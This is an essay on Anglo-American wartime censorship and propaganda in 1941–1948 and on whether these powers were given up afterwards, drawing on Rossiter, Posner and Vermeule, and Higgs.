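Davis thought films were the easiest way to put propaganda into people's minds, because an audience watching a story did not "realize that they are being propagandized". The OWI's Bureau of Motion Pictures, under Lowell Mellett, a former newspaper editor and aide to Roosevelt, tried to act on this. In the summer of 1942 it gave the studios a manual in which it asked them to consider whether each picture would help win the war and encouraged themes such as shared sacrifice and the strength of the Allies.

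General advice had limited influence, so the bureau began asking studios for scripts before filming, when changes were still cheap. Its reviewers looked for anything that made Americans seem indifferent to the war, insulted an ally or showed the country in a bad light, and then suggested cuts or new scenes. By 1943 every major studio except Paramount was submitting scripts. The OWI had reviewed 1,652 scripts by the end of the war.

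The OWI could not stop a studio from making or showing a film in the United States, but it could give its opinion to the Office of Censorship, which could refuse to let the film leave the country. Studios earned a large share of their income abroad, so they had a financial reason to accept the OWI's advice. Creel's committee had used export licences in the same way in 1918. After Congress cut the OWI's domestic budget in 1943, the Overseas Branch took over reviewing films and had an even better reason to concentrate on what foreigners would see.

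The separation of the two agencies therefore broke down mainly in film. The OWI advised studios on content, and the Office of Censorship could block the export of films that ignored the advice. Studios that changed scripts technically did so voluntarily, but they risked losing foreign sales if they refused, a risk that newspaper editors did not face when they turned down Price's requests.

### Compulsory censorship at the border

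Navy censors in New York received their orders at 9.23 p.m. on 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. About a hundred censors, including twenty-five newspapermen with naval commissions, were soon at work at 67 Broad Street, the navy's censorship headquarters in the First World War. Congress had not yet passed the law under which the new censorship office would operate.

The First War Powers Act of 18 December 1941 allowed the President to censor mail, cables, radio messages and other communications between the United States and foreign countries. McDaniel notes that anyone who evaded this censorship faced up to ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. The next day Roosevelt set up the Office of Censorship by Executive Order 8985, which Summers reprints in shortened form. The order told the director, Byron Price, to censor these communications "in his absolute discretion".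 It also covered communications carried on any ship that called at an American port on its way to or from another country. Price did not have to wait for detailed regulations, and only the President could overrule him.

Price disliked censorship and later advised that only people who shared that dislike should practise it. He took the job on condition that he report directly to Roosevelt and that the press code remain voluntary.

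The Office of Censorship took over the army's and navy's censors in March 1942 and hired thousands of civilians. Teachers, housewives, bankers and linguists opened letters in post offices around the country. The staff reached 14,462 in February 1943, according to official figures that McDaniel cites. Every week they checked about 350,000 cables and telegrams and listened to 25,000 international telephone calls. The office also had film reviewers in New York, Los Angeles and Rochester.

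Foreign correspondents could negotiate with the censors to some extent. Before March 1942, they often did not know what the censors had cut. From that month, a reporter sending a cable from New York could have the censor transmit the edited version at once and explain the cuts later, or hold the cable until the two had spoken. The navy's censors there handled about 200,000 words of press copy a day and received no more than six appeals.

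flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war* quotes Price's final report, in which he said his office had to deprive the enemy of information and goods and collect intelligence to use against him. His staff kept watch lists of people and companies whose messages interested other departments, and a "white list" of government agents whose mail they did not censor. The National Archives holds 4,340 rolls of microfilm with the texts of intercepted messages. Almost all of the office's intelligence records are sealed, and nobody may read them without the President's permission. Measured by staff and records, the office was mostly a large operation for reading private mail, although Americans remember it for its polite requests to editors.

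### How the voluntary codes worked

Roosevelt asked Price to coordinate the voluntary effort already under way, but neither the Act nor Roosevelt's order gave Price control over what newspapers told American readers. Price published a code for the press on 15 January 1942, and a code for radio followed the next day. The codes applied to more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly or twice-weekly papers and 925 radio stations. In February 1942 the radio division had a staff of five.

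The press code listed subjects on which editors should print only information released by an "appropriate authority". These included troop, ship and aircraft movements, the location of fortifications, details of war production, and the weather. On other subjects, editors were to ask themselves, "Is this information I would like to have if I were the enemy?" Price published a stricter and more detailed version dated 15 June. He also promised that the code would not mean a blackout of news or opinion.

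Price thought everything else depended on this code. He told editors in April 1942 that once a newspaper printed a fact, it was very hard to keep it off the radio. Once a station broadcast it, people abroad would hear it. After that, there was little point in cutting it from letters and cables.

*Fortune* magazine had made a strong case against this kind of reasoning six months before Pearl Harbor. It argued that German agents did not need newspapers, since they could take a job in an aircraft factory or watch a warship from the waterfront. Withholding a story from the press might therefore hide it from the public but not from the enemy. Price answered that rumours are a poor substitute for reporting. People who saw a ship sink would tell a dozen different stories, but newspapers had trained staff to find out which was true, and he saw no reason for them to do that work for enemy agents.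 His argument was persuasive about ships but less so about factories, where a spy employed there could count what came off the line. David Lawrence, a prominent editor, complained in March 1942 that secrecy about production figures was allowing officials to hide their incompetence.

A case from Pennsylvania shows how the system worked when everyone cooperated. A newspaper wanted to report an $8 million extension to a munitions plant beside a busy road. The whole town could see the foundations, but managers would not talk about it. The city editor telephoned the paper's Washington correspondent, who called the navy. The navy privately confirmed the facts and suggested asking either the Office of Censorship or the officials in charge of aid to allies, for whom the plant would be working.

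The correspondent took the question to John Sorrells, Price's assistant for the press. Sorrells found the relevant clause, which allowed papers to report what the public could easily observe. After confirming that the paper sold mainly in its own area, he allowed the story, provided that the paper did not describe the plant too precisely and that nobody sent the report beyond the paper's usual circulation area. Sorrells could not have stopped the editor from printing the story without asking, but the editor had his answer fifteen minutes after his first call.

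### The Memphis tornado

The codes restricted weather news because submarines off the coast could pick up American broadcasts, and forecasts could help them or bombers plan an attack. Newspapers could print local forecasts, but radio stations needed official permission for almost any mention of the weather. In March 1942 the censors told baseball commentators not to say that rain had stopped a game, only that the game was off. These instructions survive with the Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943).

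On the afternoon of 16 March 1942 a tornado struck the area around Memphis, Tennessee, killing about 125 people across three states. The city's four radio stations had no agreed way to cover it. WMC and WMPS followed the code strictly and telegraphed Washington for permission. WREC and WHBQ broadcast appeals at 6.57 p.m. for doctors and nurses to report for duty, but said as little as possible about where the storm had hit.

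Worried listeners began telephoning all four stations. At nine o'clock WHBQ stopped following the code and broadcast details from a news agency, including damage to a hospital. WMC admitted at 9.30 that there had been a storm, but by then people in Memphis could buy a newspaper that covered it extensively. Half an hour later WMC's announcer explained that censorship prevented him from giving details. WMPS waited until Washington's permission arrived just before eleven, and all the stations then broadcast full reports.

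Afterwards the station managers argued about who had broken the rules. One said that his rivals' conduct might lead the government to cut off news services to radio altogether. Another said that calling for doctors in an emergency was within the spirit of the code. The June revision settled part of the dispute by allowing stations to broadcast emergency warnings that the Weather Bureau had released for that purpose, but they still had to clear news of a tornado's effects with the censors, case by case. In October 1943 the office lifted most weather restrictions but kept those on unofficial forecasts, wind direction and air pressure.

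Nobody appears to have punished WHBQ. The station that obeyed most strictly lost its audience to competitors and left people without news of a disaster. Cooperation therefore depended on broadcasters believing that their rivals would obey too, and on the censors answering quickly, but that night the censors took several hours.

### Where the codes went beyond military secrets

The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942) also covered entertainment. A spy might request a particular song as a signal, so the code asked stations to refuse telephone requests and to hold written ones for an unspecified time before playing them. It discouraged street interviews, since anyone might seize the microphone. Price later estimated that losing these interviews alone had cost stations tens of millions of dollars. The code also asked stations to avoid dramas that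 attempted "to portray the horrors of war", a request that looks more like concern for morale than an effort to protect secrets.

Censorship also extended to news of racial conflict. In early April 1942, a fight between black and white soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, left three people dead. The army asked stations not to report it until the facts were clear, then lifted its request, but Harold Ryan, Price's assistant for radio, kept the ban in place. His office said the story's news value did not outweigh the harm it would do, and noted that enemy propaganda was exploiting American racial conflict. By that standard, the censors could have kept many embarrassing domestic stories off the air.

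Censorship was not truly voluntary for foreign-language broadcasters. The code of December 1943 made the Office of Censorship responsible for removing from the air anyone whose work in foreign-language broadcasting it judged a danger to the war effort. The Office could consider a person's past conduct as well as their scripts. Station managers had to report staff they suspected, keep copies of every script and employ linguists to check that speakers did not depart from the text.

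Roosevelt found the codes convenient. Because they covered the President's movements, he could tour war factories for two weeks in September 1942, in front of tens of thousands of people, with almost no mention in the press until he returned. That secrecy had an obvious security purpose, but he also used the rule to conceal frequent weekends at his home in Hyde Park. Price wrote privately that the President had "greatly abused" the press's cooperation, but because Price answered only to Roosevelt, he was in no position to stop him.

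### The *Chicago Tribune* and Midway

The most serious test of the voluntary system came from the *Chicago Tribune*, which loathed the President. On 7 June 1942, as the Battle of Midway was ending, the *Tribune* reported on its front page that the navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance, and it listed Japanese warships by name. The navy had learned of the plan by breaking a Japanese naval code, and the *Tribune*'s list closely matched one in a secret message from Admiral Chester Nimitz. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen the message on the ship bringing him home from an earlier battle. He did not mention codebreaking, but naval officers feared that the Japanese would realize their code had been broken and change their codes.

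The next day the censors warned radio stations not to broadcast anything about naval deployments in American waters of the Pacific that suggested advance knowledge of enemy movements. A copy of the warning survives in the files of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station. The warning does not mention the article, but the timing makes a connection likely.

The *Tribune* had not submitted the story to Price's office and was not required to. It was unclear whether the story violated the censorship code. The 15 June version of the code, dated eight days after the story, asked newspapers not to reveal the identity or location of enemy ships in any waters. Summers's reprint marks that passage as new or revised, which suggests that the January wording had been open to interpretation.

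Since the code carried no penalties, the government turned to the Espionage Act. William Mitchell, a former attorney general, took the case to a federal grand jury in Chicago that August. A witness could hardly explain why a list of Japanese ships was so dangerous without revealing that the navy was reading Japanese messages. The navy did not let its officers give that evidence, and the grand jury refused to charge anyone. Japan does not seem to have noticed the article.

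The law was therefore hardest to enforce when the secret was most important, because a trial would have confirmed it. The case failed even though the administration would have been glad to see the *Tribune*'s publisher, Robert McCormick, convicted, as he was one of Roosevelt's bitterest opponents. American officials needed a jury to punish a newspaper, whereas in Britain that spring Herbert Morrison could have closed the *Daily Mirror* by signing an order.

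Editors still had reason to fear the government. The *Tribune* was rich enough to afford a summer under criminal investigation, but few small newspapers were. The Post Office could also act against a publication without a jury. In April 1942 it stopped carrying *Social Justice*, the magazine of the radio priest Charles Coughlin, under the Espionage Act, and the magazine closed.

### The President's power over radio

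Broadcasters were in a weaker position than newspapers because they needed a government licence and were subject to section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934. This section let the President suspend or change the rules for any station, close it and remove its equipment, or let a government department take control of it. He could do so once he had proclaimed that there was a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, or in order to preserve American neutrality. The government had to pay the owner fair compensation, but it did not need a court order or evidence of wrongdoing by the station.

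Three days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt delegated some of this authority to the Defense Communications Board. Its chairman, James Lawrence Fly, also headed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issued the licences. Fly assured broadcasters that the government did not intend a general takeover. The army had already silenced stations along the Pacific coast at night because it feared that enemy aircraft would navigate by their signals.

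Radio stations could be pressured without a formal order. In February 1942 an army command in Los Angeles, worried about coded messages, told stations through an FCC inspector to drop song requests and advertisements with customer testimonials. Some stations reportedly heard they would be shut down if they refused, and the networks complied at once. Such decisions were supposed to belong to the Office of Censorship, so Ryan and the War Department sent an official to California to sort out the confusion.

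Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, warned that if the FCC merely hinted that a station might lose its licence over a commentator's attacks on officials, the commentator would soon change what he said. The public would hear about the suppression of a newspaper and could object, but might never learn of a private warning to a broadcaster. Norman Thomas, the Socialist leader, thought stations were already censoring themselves, more from fear of what the government might do than because of anything it had done.

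Early in 1942, Attorney General Francis Biddle advised Price that he had almost unlimited authority over broadcasting. But Price persuaded the military and the rest of the government to try voluntary censorship first. He feared that if the government took over the radio stations for the war, it would keep them permanently.

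## The view that the powers were given back

The best case for this view is that Britain and the United States gave up their main powers over opinion quickly and openly, and that Britain gave up the harshest of them while it was still at war with Japan. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), credited Britain's Home Secretary with an "all-time record" for abandoning emergency powers swiftly. This case does not depend on every wartime control having ended in 1945, and many British controls over prices, labour and materials lasted into the 1950s.

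### The Defence Regulations and victory in Europe

The British government began giving up wartime powers before the war was won. In September 1944 Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, gave MPs a list of restrictions that his departments had already abolished (Hansard, 1944). People could again buy large-scale maps without a licence and carry a radio in a car without permission. Regional officials could no longer order the detention of suspects.

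Meanwhile, officials sorted the remaining Defence Regulations by how soon they could cancel each one. In History Commons' *Summary of Proposals for Revocation or Retention of Defence Regulations*, Stage B is the end of fighting in all theatres of war, and Stage C falls six to twelve months later. Stage A was evidently the defeat of Germany. Officials also drafted the cancelling order in advance and left the date blank, as History Commons' *Order in Council Revoking and Amending Certain Defence Regulations* (1945) shows. An Order in Council is a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice. Under the Emergency Powers (Defence) Acts, ministers could use one to make, change or cancel a regulation without asking Parliament first.

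The order took effect on 9 May 1945, the day after Britain celebrated victory in Europe. Morrison told the Commons that it revoked 84 general regulations entirely and 25 in part, along with five special codes. The Press' *British Defence Regulations* (1945) reports his list of the revoked regulations that had most troubled Parliament. They included Regulations 2C and 2D, which dealt with publications opposing the war, and Regulation 18B, under which the government had imprisoned the fascist leader Oswald Mosley and many others without trial.

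Morrison also revoked the rule against reports likely to cause alarm and despondency. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Defence Regulations* (1945) lists the special power to prohibit processions and meetings among those revoked. The government released everyone it still held under the detention rules, except one foreigner awaiting deportation.

The date 2D ended is the best evidence for this view. Britain was still fighting Japan, and Morrison gave that war as his reason for keeping other regulations, so he could have kept 2D on the same ground. After the First World War, by comparison, the US Congress took almost 28 months to repeal the Sedition Act.

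But Morrison lost little by giving up 2D. The Communist Party, whose newspaper he had banned under it, had supported the war since 1941, and no sizeable group in Britain opposed the war with Japan. Ministers could also have made 2D again overnight until February 1946, because the Acts under which they had made it stayed in force until then. They were still using those Acts in November 1945, when they amended another regulation by Order in Council. The Commons objected, and Hansard (1945) records that the King agreed in December to annul the amendment. Sydney Silverman had tried to have 2D annulled in the same way in 1940, but lost.

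### How Truman closed the American agencies

American censorship stopped within days of Japan's surrender. President Truman closed the Office of Censorship by Executive Order 9631 of 28 September 1945, *Termination of the Office of Censorship*, in which he noted that censorship of communications had already ended at his direction (Truman, 1945). He preserved legal proceedings and forfeitures dating from before 16 August, two days after he announced the surrender. The office stayed open until 15 November only to wind up its affairs, and its remaining staff, money and records then went to the Treasury.

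Truman had ordered the OWI closed a month earlier, in three steps that Truman Library's *Executive Order 9608* sets out. On 31 August he moved its foreign information work to a temporary service in the State Department and gave two smaller functions, including the review of federal publications, to the Bureau of the Budget. On 15 September he abolished its remaining functions. The office and the post of director formally existed until 31 December.

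Most of the functions that Truman abolished outright were aimed at Americans. This supports the view that the powers were given back, because citizens of a democracy have most reason to fear propaganda that their own government directs at them. However, Congress had already cut most of the Domestic Branch's funding in 1943, which weakens this evidence.

### The end of British censorship and of the emergency Acts

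On 4 September 1945 a correspondent found the press censorship department of the Ministry of Information deserted, six years after it had begun work. Its censors had handled 665,560 submissions totalling 183 million words, according to the Evening Post's *Censorship Ended* (1945). But censors were still reading press dispatches from Field Marshal Montgomery's headquarters in Germany. The War Office may have forgotten to issue an order to stop, though some people suspected that it wanted to keep control of news from Germany for a while.

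Harold Ffoulkes, president of the Institute of Journalists, warned that politicians might go on trying to keep information from the press even after censorship ended, because the official "passion for secrecy" was "not wholly a legacy" of the war. Revoking the censorship powers could not prevent this, since a department can hide a fact from reporters by declining to tell them.

The emergency Acts ended because of a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Parliament passed the 1939 Act for one year and in 1940 lengthened the term to two. After that, ministers had to ask both Houses for each further year. The motion of July 1944 (Hansard, 1944) covered every Defence Regulation made since August 1939, so a defeat would have ended them all. In June 1945 the Lord Chancellor told the Lords that the Acts were never to last more than twelve months at a time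 (Hansard, 1945). The last extension was for only six months.

The Acts expired on 24 February 1946. The Colonial Secretary later confirmed in Hansard (1946) that the general body of emergency powers in the colonies had lapsed on the same day. The Ministry of Information closed on 31 March.

The sunset clause affected how officials behaved. In a committee paper held by History Commons, they warned that it might not be practical to renew the Acts again after February 1946. Expiry would then end regulations that departments wanted to keep until the spring, the summer or even later. Because of the expiry date, departments could not keep those regulations by doing nothing, and the government had to tell Parliament which powers it still wanted.

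### The controls that Parliament continued

The British government mostly wanted to keep economic powers. Churchill's wartime coalition planned a bill to continue them, the Conservative caretaker government dropped it, and the new Labour government revived it, as a minister recalled in Hansard (1947). The bill became the Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Act of December 1945, which continued controls over labour, prices, transport and materials for five years, though the Conservatives tried to limit it to two.

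In October 1945 a minister told the Commons that Parliament had granted the wartime powers for war and would have to expressly authorise their use in peacetime (Hansard, 1945). The new bill's long title also included a promise of "more effective Parliamentary control" over the regulations (Hansard, 1945). Japan's sudden defeat forced a late change to the bill. Ministers had expected the emergency Acts to last long enough to cover most of the work of demobilising the forces and selling surplus stores. Once they decided to let those Acts expire in February, they had to add these purposes to the bill, one of them explained (Hansard, 1945).

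In August 1947, during a severe economic crisis, Parliament extended the purposes of the economic powers so far that, in Rossiter's opinion, ministers could conceivably have forced every able-bodied Briton into productive work. In November 1951 the Commons was still debating whether to renew the powers, which covered areas including shipping, land, prices and labour (Hansard, 1951). The Conservatives, who had wanted the powers to end after two years, were by then in office and asking for the renewal.

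Parliament dealt with most of the other remaining powers in the Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions) Act of February 1946. Rossiter describes these as "a few non-controversial controls", which understates their number. Chuter Ede, the Labour Home Secretary, counted about 50 general regulations and all or part of some 26 codes (Hansard, 1947). Some affected personal liberty. According to Hansard's *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions)*, the government kept its control over passengers entering and leaving the country, partly to stop people from emigrating during a shortage of workers.

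The minister who took this bill through the Lords was embarrassed by it. In Hansard (1946) he said he hoped it would be like a mule, with "neither pride of ancestry nor hope of posterity". But an early draft, in History Commons' *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions)* (1945), already provided for making some regulations permanent, and the *Emergency Laws (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1947* gave more of them "permanent effect". The temporary part still shrank quickly. In December 1948 Ede asked the Commons to renew a single section of the 1946 Act, and he said in Hansard (1948) that only one Defence Regulation was continuing in the same way.

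Neither the coalition's planners nor the Labour government revived Regulation 2D in any of this legislation, although they had suitable bills before Parliament and Labour had a large majority. Ministers kept the powers that still served a purpose. They kept controls on prices and shipping because shortages outlasted the war and Labour wanted to plan the economy, but the power to ban newspapers was aimed at opposition to the war and was no longer needed once the war ended. If governments had kept emergency powers out of habit or neglect, this power should have survived too.

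The contrast is good evidence that governments don't hold on to every power they gain, but much weaker evidence that they will give up a power they still find useful. Ministers gave up powers they no longer needed, and nobody tested whether they would have given up the power to ban newspapers if they had still wanted it.

### Rossiter's tests for temporary crisis government

Rossiter argued that a democracy's ordinary system of government is designed for peace and often cannot cope with a great crisis, so the government must temporarily take more power and leave citizens fewer rights. He called this "constitutional dictatorship" and thought it legitimate only if its sole purpose was to end the crisis and restore normal life. He admitted that the phrase was a "convenient hyperbole" for the United States, which had stayed close to its peacetime constitution even in war.

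He proposed eleven tests for judging such a government. The wartime controls on information pass some of them easily and others only in part.

| Rossiter's test | The record on wartime information |
|---|---|
| Use emergency powers only if they are necessary to preserve the state | Doubtful for the *Daily Worker* ban, since Morrison did not claim that the paper had yet done serious damage |
| Do not let the people who will hold the powers decide to start them | Parliament passed the British Acts, but Roosevelt created both American agencies by his own orders |
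| Provide for an end from the beginning | Britain had a sunset clause; American war powers generally ran for the length of the war or to a fixed date |
| Act within the constitution and the law | Mostly met, but American censors started work eleven days before Congress passed the censorship law |
| Go no further than the crisis requires | Doubtful for Regulation 2D, which Morrison used without first trying the milder 2C |
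| Make no permanent changes through emergency measures | Parliament made some Defence Regulations permanent, but by ordinary legislation, which Rossiter allows |
| Include every group that supports the constitution | Britain had a coalition; Republicans accused the OWI of campaigning for Roosevelt |
| Hold officials responsible for what they did | Hard to judge for American mail censorship, because its intelligence records remain closed |
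| Do not let the people who hold the powers decide when to end them | Met only in part |
| End the powers when the crisis ends | Met by Regulation 2D, though the *Daily Worker* ban had outlasted the paper's opposition to the war by more than a year |
| Return as fully as possible to earlier conditions | Largely met for press censorship, but not for economic controls |

This view is hardest to reconcile with the rule that the holders of emergency powers should not decide when to end them. Morrison had used Regulation 2D, and he and his colleagues chose the day it ended. Truman himself ordered the end of American censorship. The speed that Rossiter admired therefore depended on the goodwill of the people in charge. If that goodwill had failed in Britain, the expiry date set by Parliament would have forced a decision nine months later. The American order of September 1945 mentions no such deadline,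 and Rossiter complained that presidents could generally declare emergencies, and so acquire powers, on their own judgement.

Rossiter also conceded that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent change, always towards a stronger state. Each such period, he wrote, left democracy "just a little more autocratic than before". He thought the most significant lasting change in Britain was government by ministerial decree, though the war had only sped up a long trend. In the United States he pointed to a stronger presidency, weaker states and more federal control over business. He accepted these changes because he thought a country was better off becoming one-tenth of a dictatorship to save the rest of its constitution than losing everything.

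Neither of Rossiter's lists of lasting changes includes censorship or propaganda. This supports the view that the powers were given back, because he was looking for permanent effects and readily reported finding them in other areas. But he was writing in 1948 from published sources, which would not have included secret plans to revive censorship.

Smith and Cotter (1960), in *Powers of the President during crises*, quoted all eleven of his tests but rejected the idea behind them. They argued that Britain and the United States had not suspended constitutional government in their twentieth-century emergencies, so there was no dictatorship to end. They also thought that emergency government had become normal in modern democracies, and they judged it by whether the executive stayed within legal limits and answered to the public while it held its extra powers.

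Their standard fits Britain's economic controls, which ministers had to defend in Parliament year after year. Regulation 2D meets it less well. Morrison answered to the Commons for banning the *Daily Worker*, but the newspaper could not appeal to a court, and ending the power promptly does not make up for that.

William Quirk, a law professor who introduced a 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, noticed a different weakness in the tests, most of which assume that the crisis will end and normal government will soon return. Quirk was writing at the start of the War on Terrorism, when American leaders were telling the public to expect no surrender ceremony. If an emergency does not end, the government never reaches the point when it should give its powers back. Governments gave up their powers of 1939 to 1945 quickly partly because two enemies surrendered on known dates, and officials could plan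 their Stages A, B and C around them.

### Posner and Vermeule on the ratchet

The main opposing view is the ratchet effect, the claim that government power grows in a crisis and never fully returns to its earlier level. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* offers one explanation, that formal changes made in haste tend to become entrenched.

In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed the idea that emergencies do lasting damage to constitutional rights. They asked how far judges should defer to the executive in an emergency. Civil libertarians argued that deference does hidden harm, because the executive comes out of each emergency with more power than it had before. If they were right, a judge who allowed a harsh measure for the duration of a war would weaken liberty long after it ended.

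Posner and Vermeule replied that nobody had explained how this works. A mechanical ratchet has a catch that lets a wheel turn only one way. The political version needs an equivalent that lets power rise during a crisis but prevents it from falling afterward, and they found no convincing candidate. They also thought it implausible that the people who agree to emergency measures would behave irrationally in crisis after crisis, as the theory requires.

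Posner and Vermeule suggested that executive power might have grown even without emergencies, because technology and population had changed over many decades. Individual rights had also expanded, which would not be expected if liberty were being steadily lost. They were equally unconvinced by the optimistic theory that emergencies ratchet liberty upwards.

Much of the record on wartime information fits their argument. If each crisis started from a higher level of power, the American government should have had more control over newspapers in 1942 than in 1917. But Price's press code, like Creel's card of requests, had no legal force. British economic controls did survive, but because ministers asked for them and Parliament voted for them, which looks more like a political choice than an irreversible growth of power.

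The Espionage Act of 1917 is harder to reconcile with Posner and Vermeule's argument. Congress passed it for the First World War without an expiry date. In 1942 the government relied on it in the *Chicago Tribune* case and again when it barred *Social Justice* from the mail, without having to ask Congress for a new law. A statute without an expiry date stays in force unless a majority votes to repeal it, and after a war most legislators have other priorities. The British Acts, by contrast, ended if legislators did nothing. Posner and Vermeule therefore go too far if they mean that no mechanism keeps wartime powers in force after a war. Ordinary legislative inertia can do so, although a well-drafted law can prevent it.

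The law professor Mark Tushnet suggested another. In their reply to him, Posner and Vermeule (2004) quote his argument that emergencies may matter because they change the constraints on decision-makers. A crisis could, for example, let a government obtain a power it had wanted for years but could not get through the legislature. This may partly explain Britain's economic controls. In 1945 Labour could renew an existing system instead of persuading Parliament to create one in peacetime. The argument does not apply to Regulation 2D, which no party tried to keep.

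### What closing an organisation does not prove

The agencies' closing dates are the least informative part of this record, although they are the most familiar. For example, the Home Secretary, not the Ministry of Information, held the power to ban newspapers, and that power ended almost eleven months before the ministry closed.

Closing an agency does not necessarily end its work. Truman's order abolishing the OWI first transferred its foreign work, along with staff, records and money, to another department.

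Truman could dissolve the Office of Censorship, which Roosevelt had created by executive order, but only Congress could repeal the section of the First War Powers Act that authorised censorship of international communications. That section stayed on the statute book after the office closed. Rossiter noted that in 1948 neither Truman nor Congress had yet moved to end the general state of emergency that dated from before Pearl Harbor.

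The ability to revive wartime powers is the hardest to give up, and Rossiter did not think democracies should try. He wrote that Britain's leaders in 1948 could claim powers as great as those of 1940 if another war came. He also urged Truman to revive a neglected wartime office as a permanent body to plan for future emergencies. His model was Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, under which officials had secretly planned the Ministry of Information in the 1930s.

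## The view that much was kept under other names

Byron Price gave Truman similar advice three years before Rossiter did. On 24 August 1945, the month he ended the American press and radio codes, Price sent the President a memo proposing a permanent commission to plan censorship for the next war.

People who believe that democracies kept much of their wartime control over information look at staff, budgets and plans rather than the dates when the ministries closed. The staff who made Britain's official posters and films moved to a smaller office with a new name, and American foreign broadcasting moved to the State Department. Britain resumed covert propaganda within three years, and officials in Washington kept censorship plans ready for another war. The evidence is strong that publicity work and censorship plans survived, but weak that compulsory control of newspapers did, since Britain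 gave it up and the United States had never had it.

### Higgs's ratchet, step by step

The best-known account of the ratchet effect comes from the American economic historian Robert Higgs, whose *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009) describes five phases. In normal times, almost every ambitious proposal has organised opponents, and groups block one another's plans. In the phase Higgs calls expansion, a crisis frightens people into demanding that the government act, though few have a definite idea how. Officials and interest groups bring out plans they could not get through before, and each interest group drops its objections to the others' schemes so that it can have its own.

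In the next phase, maturity, the new agencies learn their work, expand their budgets and fend off rivals, while the public gets used to them. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought of conscription much as they did of being hit by a drunk driver, as bad luck that people had to accept.

Retrenchment begins when the crisis ends and people lose patience with its burdens. The government cuts back, but each programme is now defended by the officials who run it, the legislators who oversee it and the private businesses that profit from it. They fight harder to keep a benefit than they would to win it in the first place. They may point to a new threat or find the agency a new job. After the First World War, for example, the US government's War Finance Corporation turned from funding war industries to funding exports, and the agency that had built merchant ships for the war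 became a government shipping line.

Normal politics then resumes with a larger government. Higgs measures the ratchet against the size government would have reached if it had kept growing at its pre-crisis rate. His measure of "true size" combines the government's size, scope and power.

The comparison is hard to make for wartime information because nobody knows how much publicity the British government would have produced in 1946 without the war. Government publicity was already growing before the war. Herbert Morrison recalled having one press officer, or perhaps two, when he was Minister of Transport around 1930, and several departments set up press branches later in the decade. A peacetime information office in 1946 is evidence of a ratchet only if it was larger or more powerful than this earlier growth alone would have made it.

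Higgs does answer Posner and Vermeule's complaint that nobody had identified what stops the ratchet from turning back. He points to the people whose jobs, contracts and influence depend on the emergency programme. Higgs and Twight (1987), in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*, add three reasons why controls last. Governments get better at running them, people who prosper under them come to approve of them, and limited controls make warnings about totalitarianism look exaggerated. Higgs and Twight think the change in public attitudes matters more than any surviving law or agency.

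Their evidence is economic, such as the peacetime return of conscription in 1948. They even illustrate their point about limited controls with a government that regulates the economy but leaves political and religious rights alone, so that point cannot simply be applied to censorship.

Higgs's theory predicts different outcomes for wartime publicity and censorship. Publicity had many supporters in 1945, including ministers with policies to explain, film-makers, advertising agencies and newspapers that sold advertising space. Editors wanted censorship to end, and few people had reason to defend it. Many of the Americans who opened mail were teachers or housewives with no career in censorship to protect. If Higgs is right, publicity should have survived openly, and censorship only where officials could keep it with few resources and out of sight, which is close to what happened.

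### Attlee's permanent information services

On 17 December 1945 Clement Attlee, the Labour Prime Minister, told the Commons that the Ministry of Information (MOI) would close. In the same statement (Hansard, 1945), he said that information services had "an important and permanent part in the machinery of government". He argued that people needed to know about government decisions that affected their daily lives, and that foreigners needed a true picture of Britain.

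Attlee said that the peacetime services would be much smaller. Each minister would control his own department's publicity, and a central office would handle the technical work. The Foreign Office would broadly supervise information overseas. No minister would be responsible only for information, but qualified Ministry of Information staff could transfer to the new services. When a Conservative MP asked whether the BBC would keep its independence, Attlee promised that it would.

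The Central Office of Information opened on 1 April 1946, the day after the Ministry of Information closed. According to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by the Central Office of Information*, it came largely from the ministry's production divisions. It also took over the ministry's regional organisation, its film unit and the Social Survey, which surveyed the public for the government. The Social Survey stayed with the office until 1967.

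The government also kept its regular place on cinema screens. In May 1948 Morrison told MPs that the Central Office still supplied a ten-minute film each month under an agreement with cinema owners. About 3,000 of the country's roughly 5,000 cinemas showed it without charge, along with some 30 very short official films a year. No other film, commercial or official, was distributed nearly as widely.

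The Central Office was much smaller than the ministry, which had employed more than 7,000 people in 1944. A Conservative MP put its staff at about 2,000 in 1948, and a minister gave the number as 1,491 for November 1950 (Hansard, 1950). These figures leave out the publicity staff of other departments, so government publicity as a whole fell by less than they suggest. The BBC's foreign broadcasts also kept their public funding. An opposition speaker put the year's spending on them at £4.5 million (Hansard, 1948), more than the Central Office's gross cost of £4,134,000.

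Two of the four layers clearly survived. Home publicity continued, and so did the capability to run a national campaign, because the production staff and regional offices stayed together. The organisation survived in part, without its minister or censors. The MOI's legal powers over the press did not pass to the new office.

### Whether a technical office is a different kind of thing

Defenders of the Central Office argued that it was not a propaganda ministry, because it had no censorship powers and worked on other departments' orders. Morrison made this case in the Commons on 13 May 1948. He had banned the *Daily Worker* as Home Secretary and was now Lord President of the Council, with general responsibility for government publicity. According to Hansard, he called the office "a production department" and compared it to the Stationery Office, which handled the government's printing. Departments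 decided what to tell the public, and their ministers answered for it in Parliament.

The comparison describes the Central Office itself fairly. In wartime the MOI could effectively veto another department's advertising campaign, whereas the Central Office could only advise and argue. But a committee of ministers, chaired by Morrison, still oversaw the coordination of publicity. Morrison had also created an Economic Information Unit, now part of the Treasury, to explain the country's economic problems. Unlike the Central Office, the unit had a message of its own. Morrison defended all this work as an MOI official could have done in 1941, claiming that without it national morale would have been "in a dangerous state through sheer ignorance".

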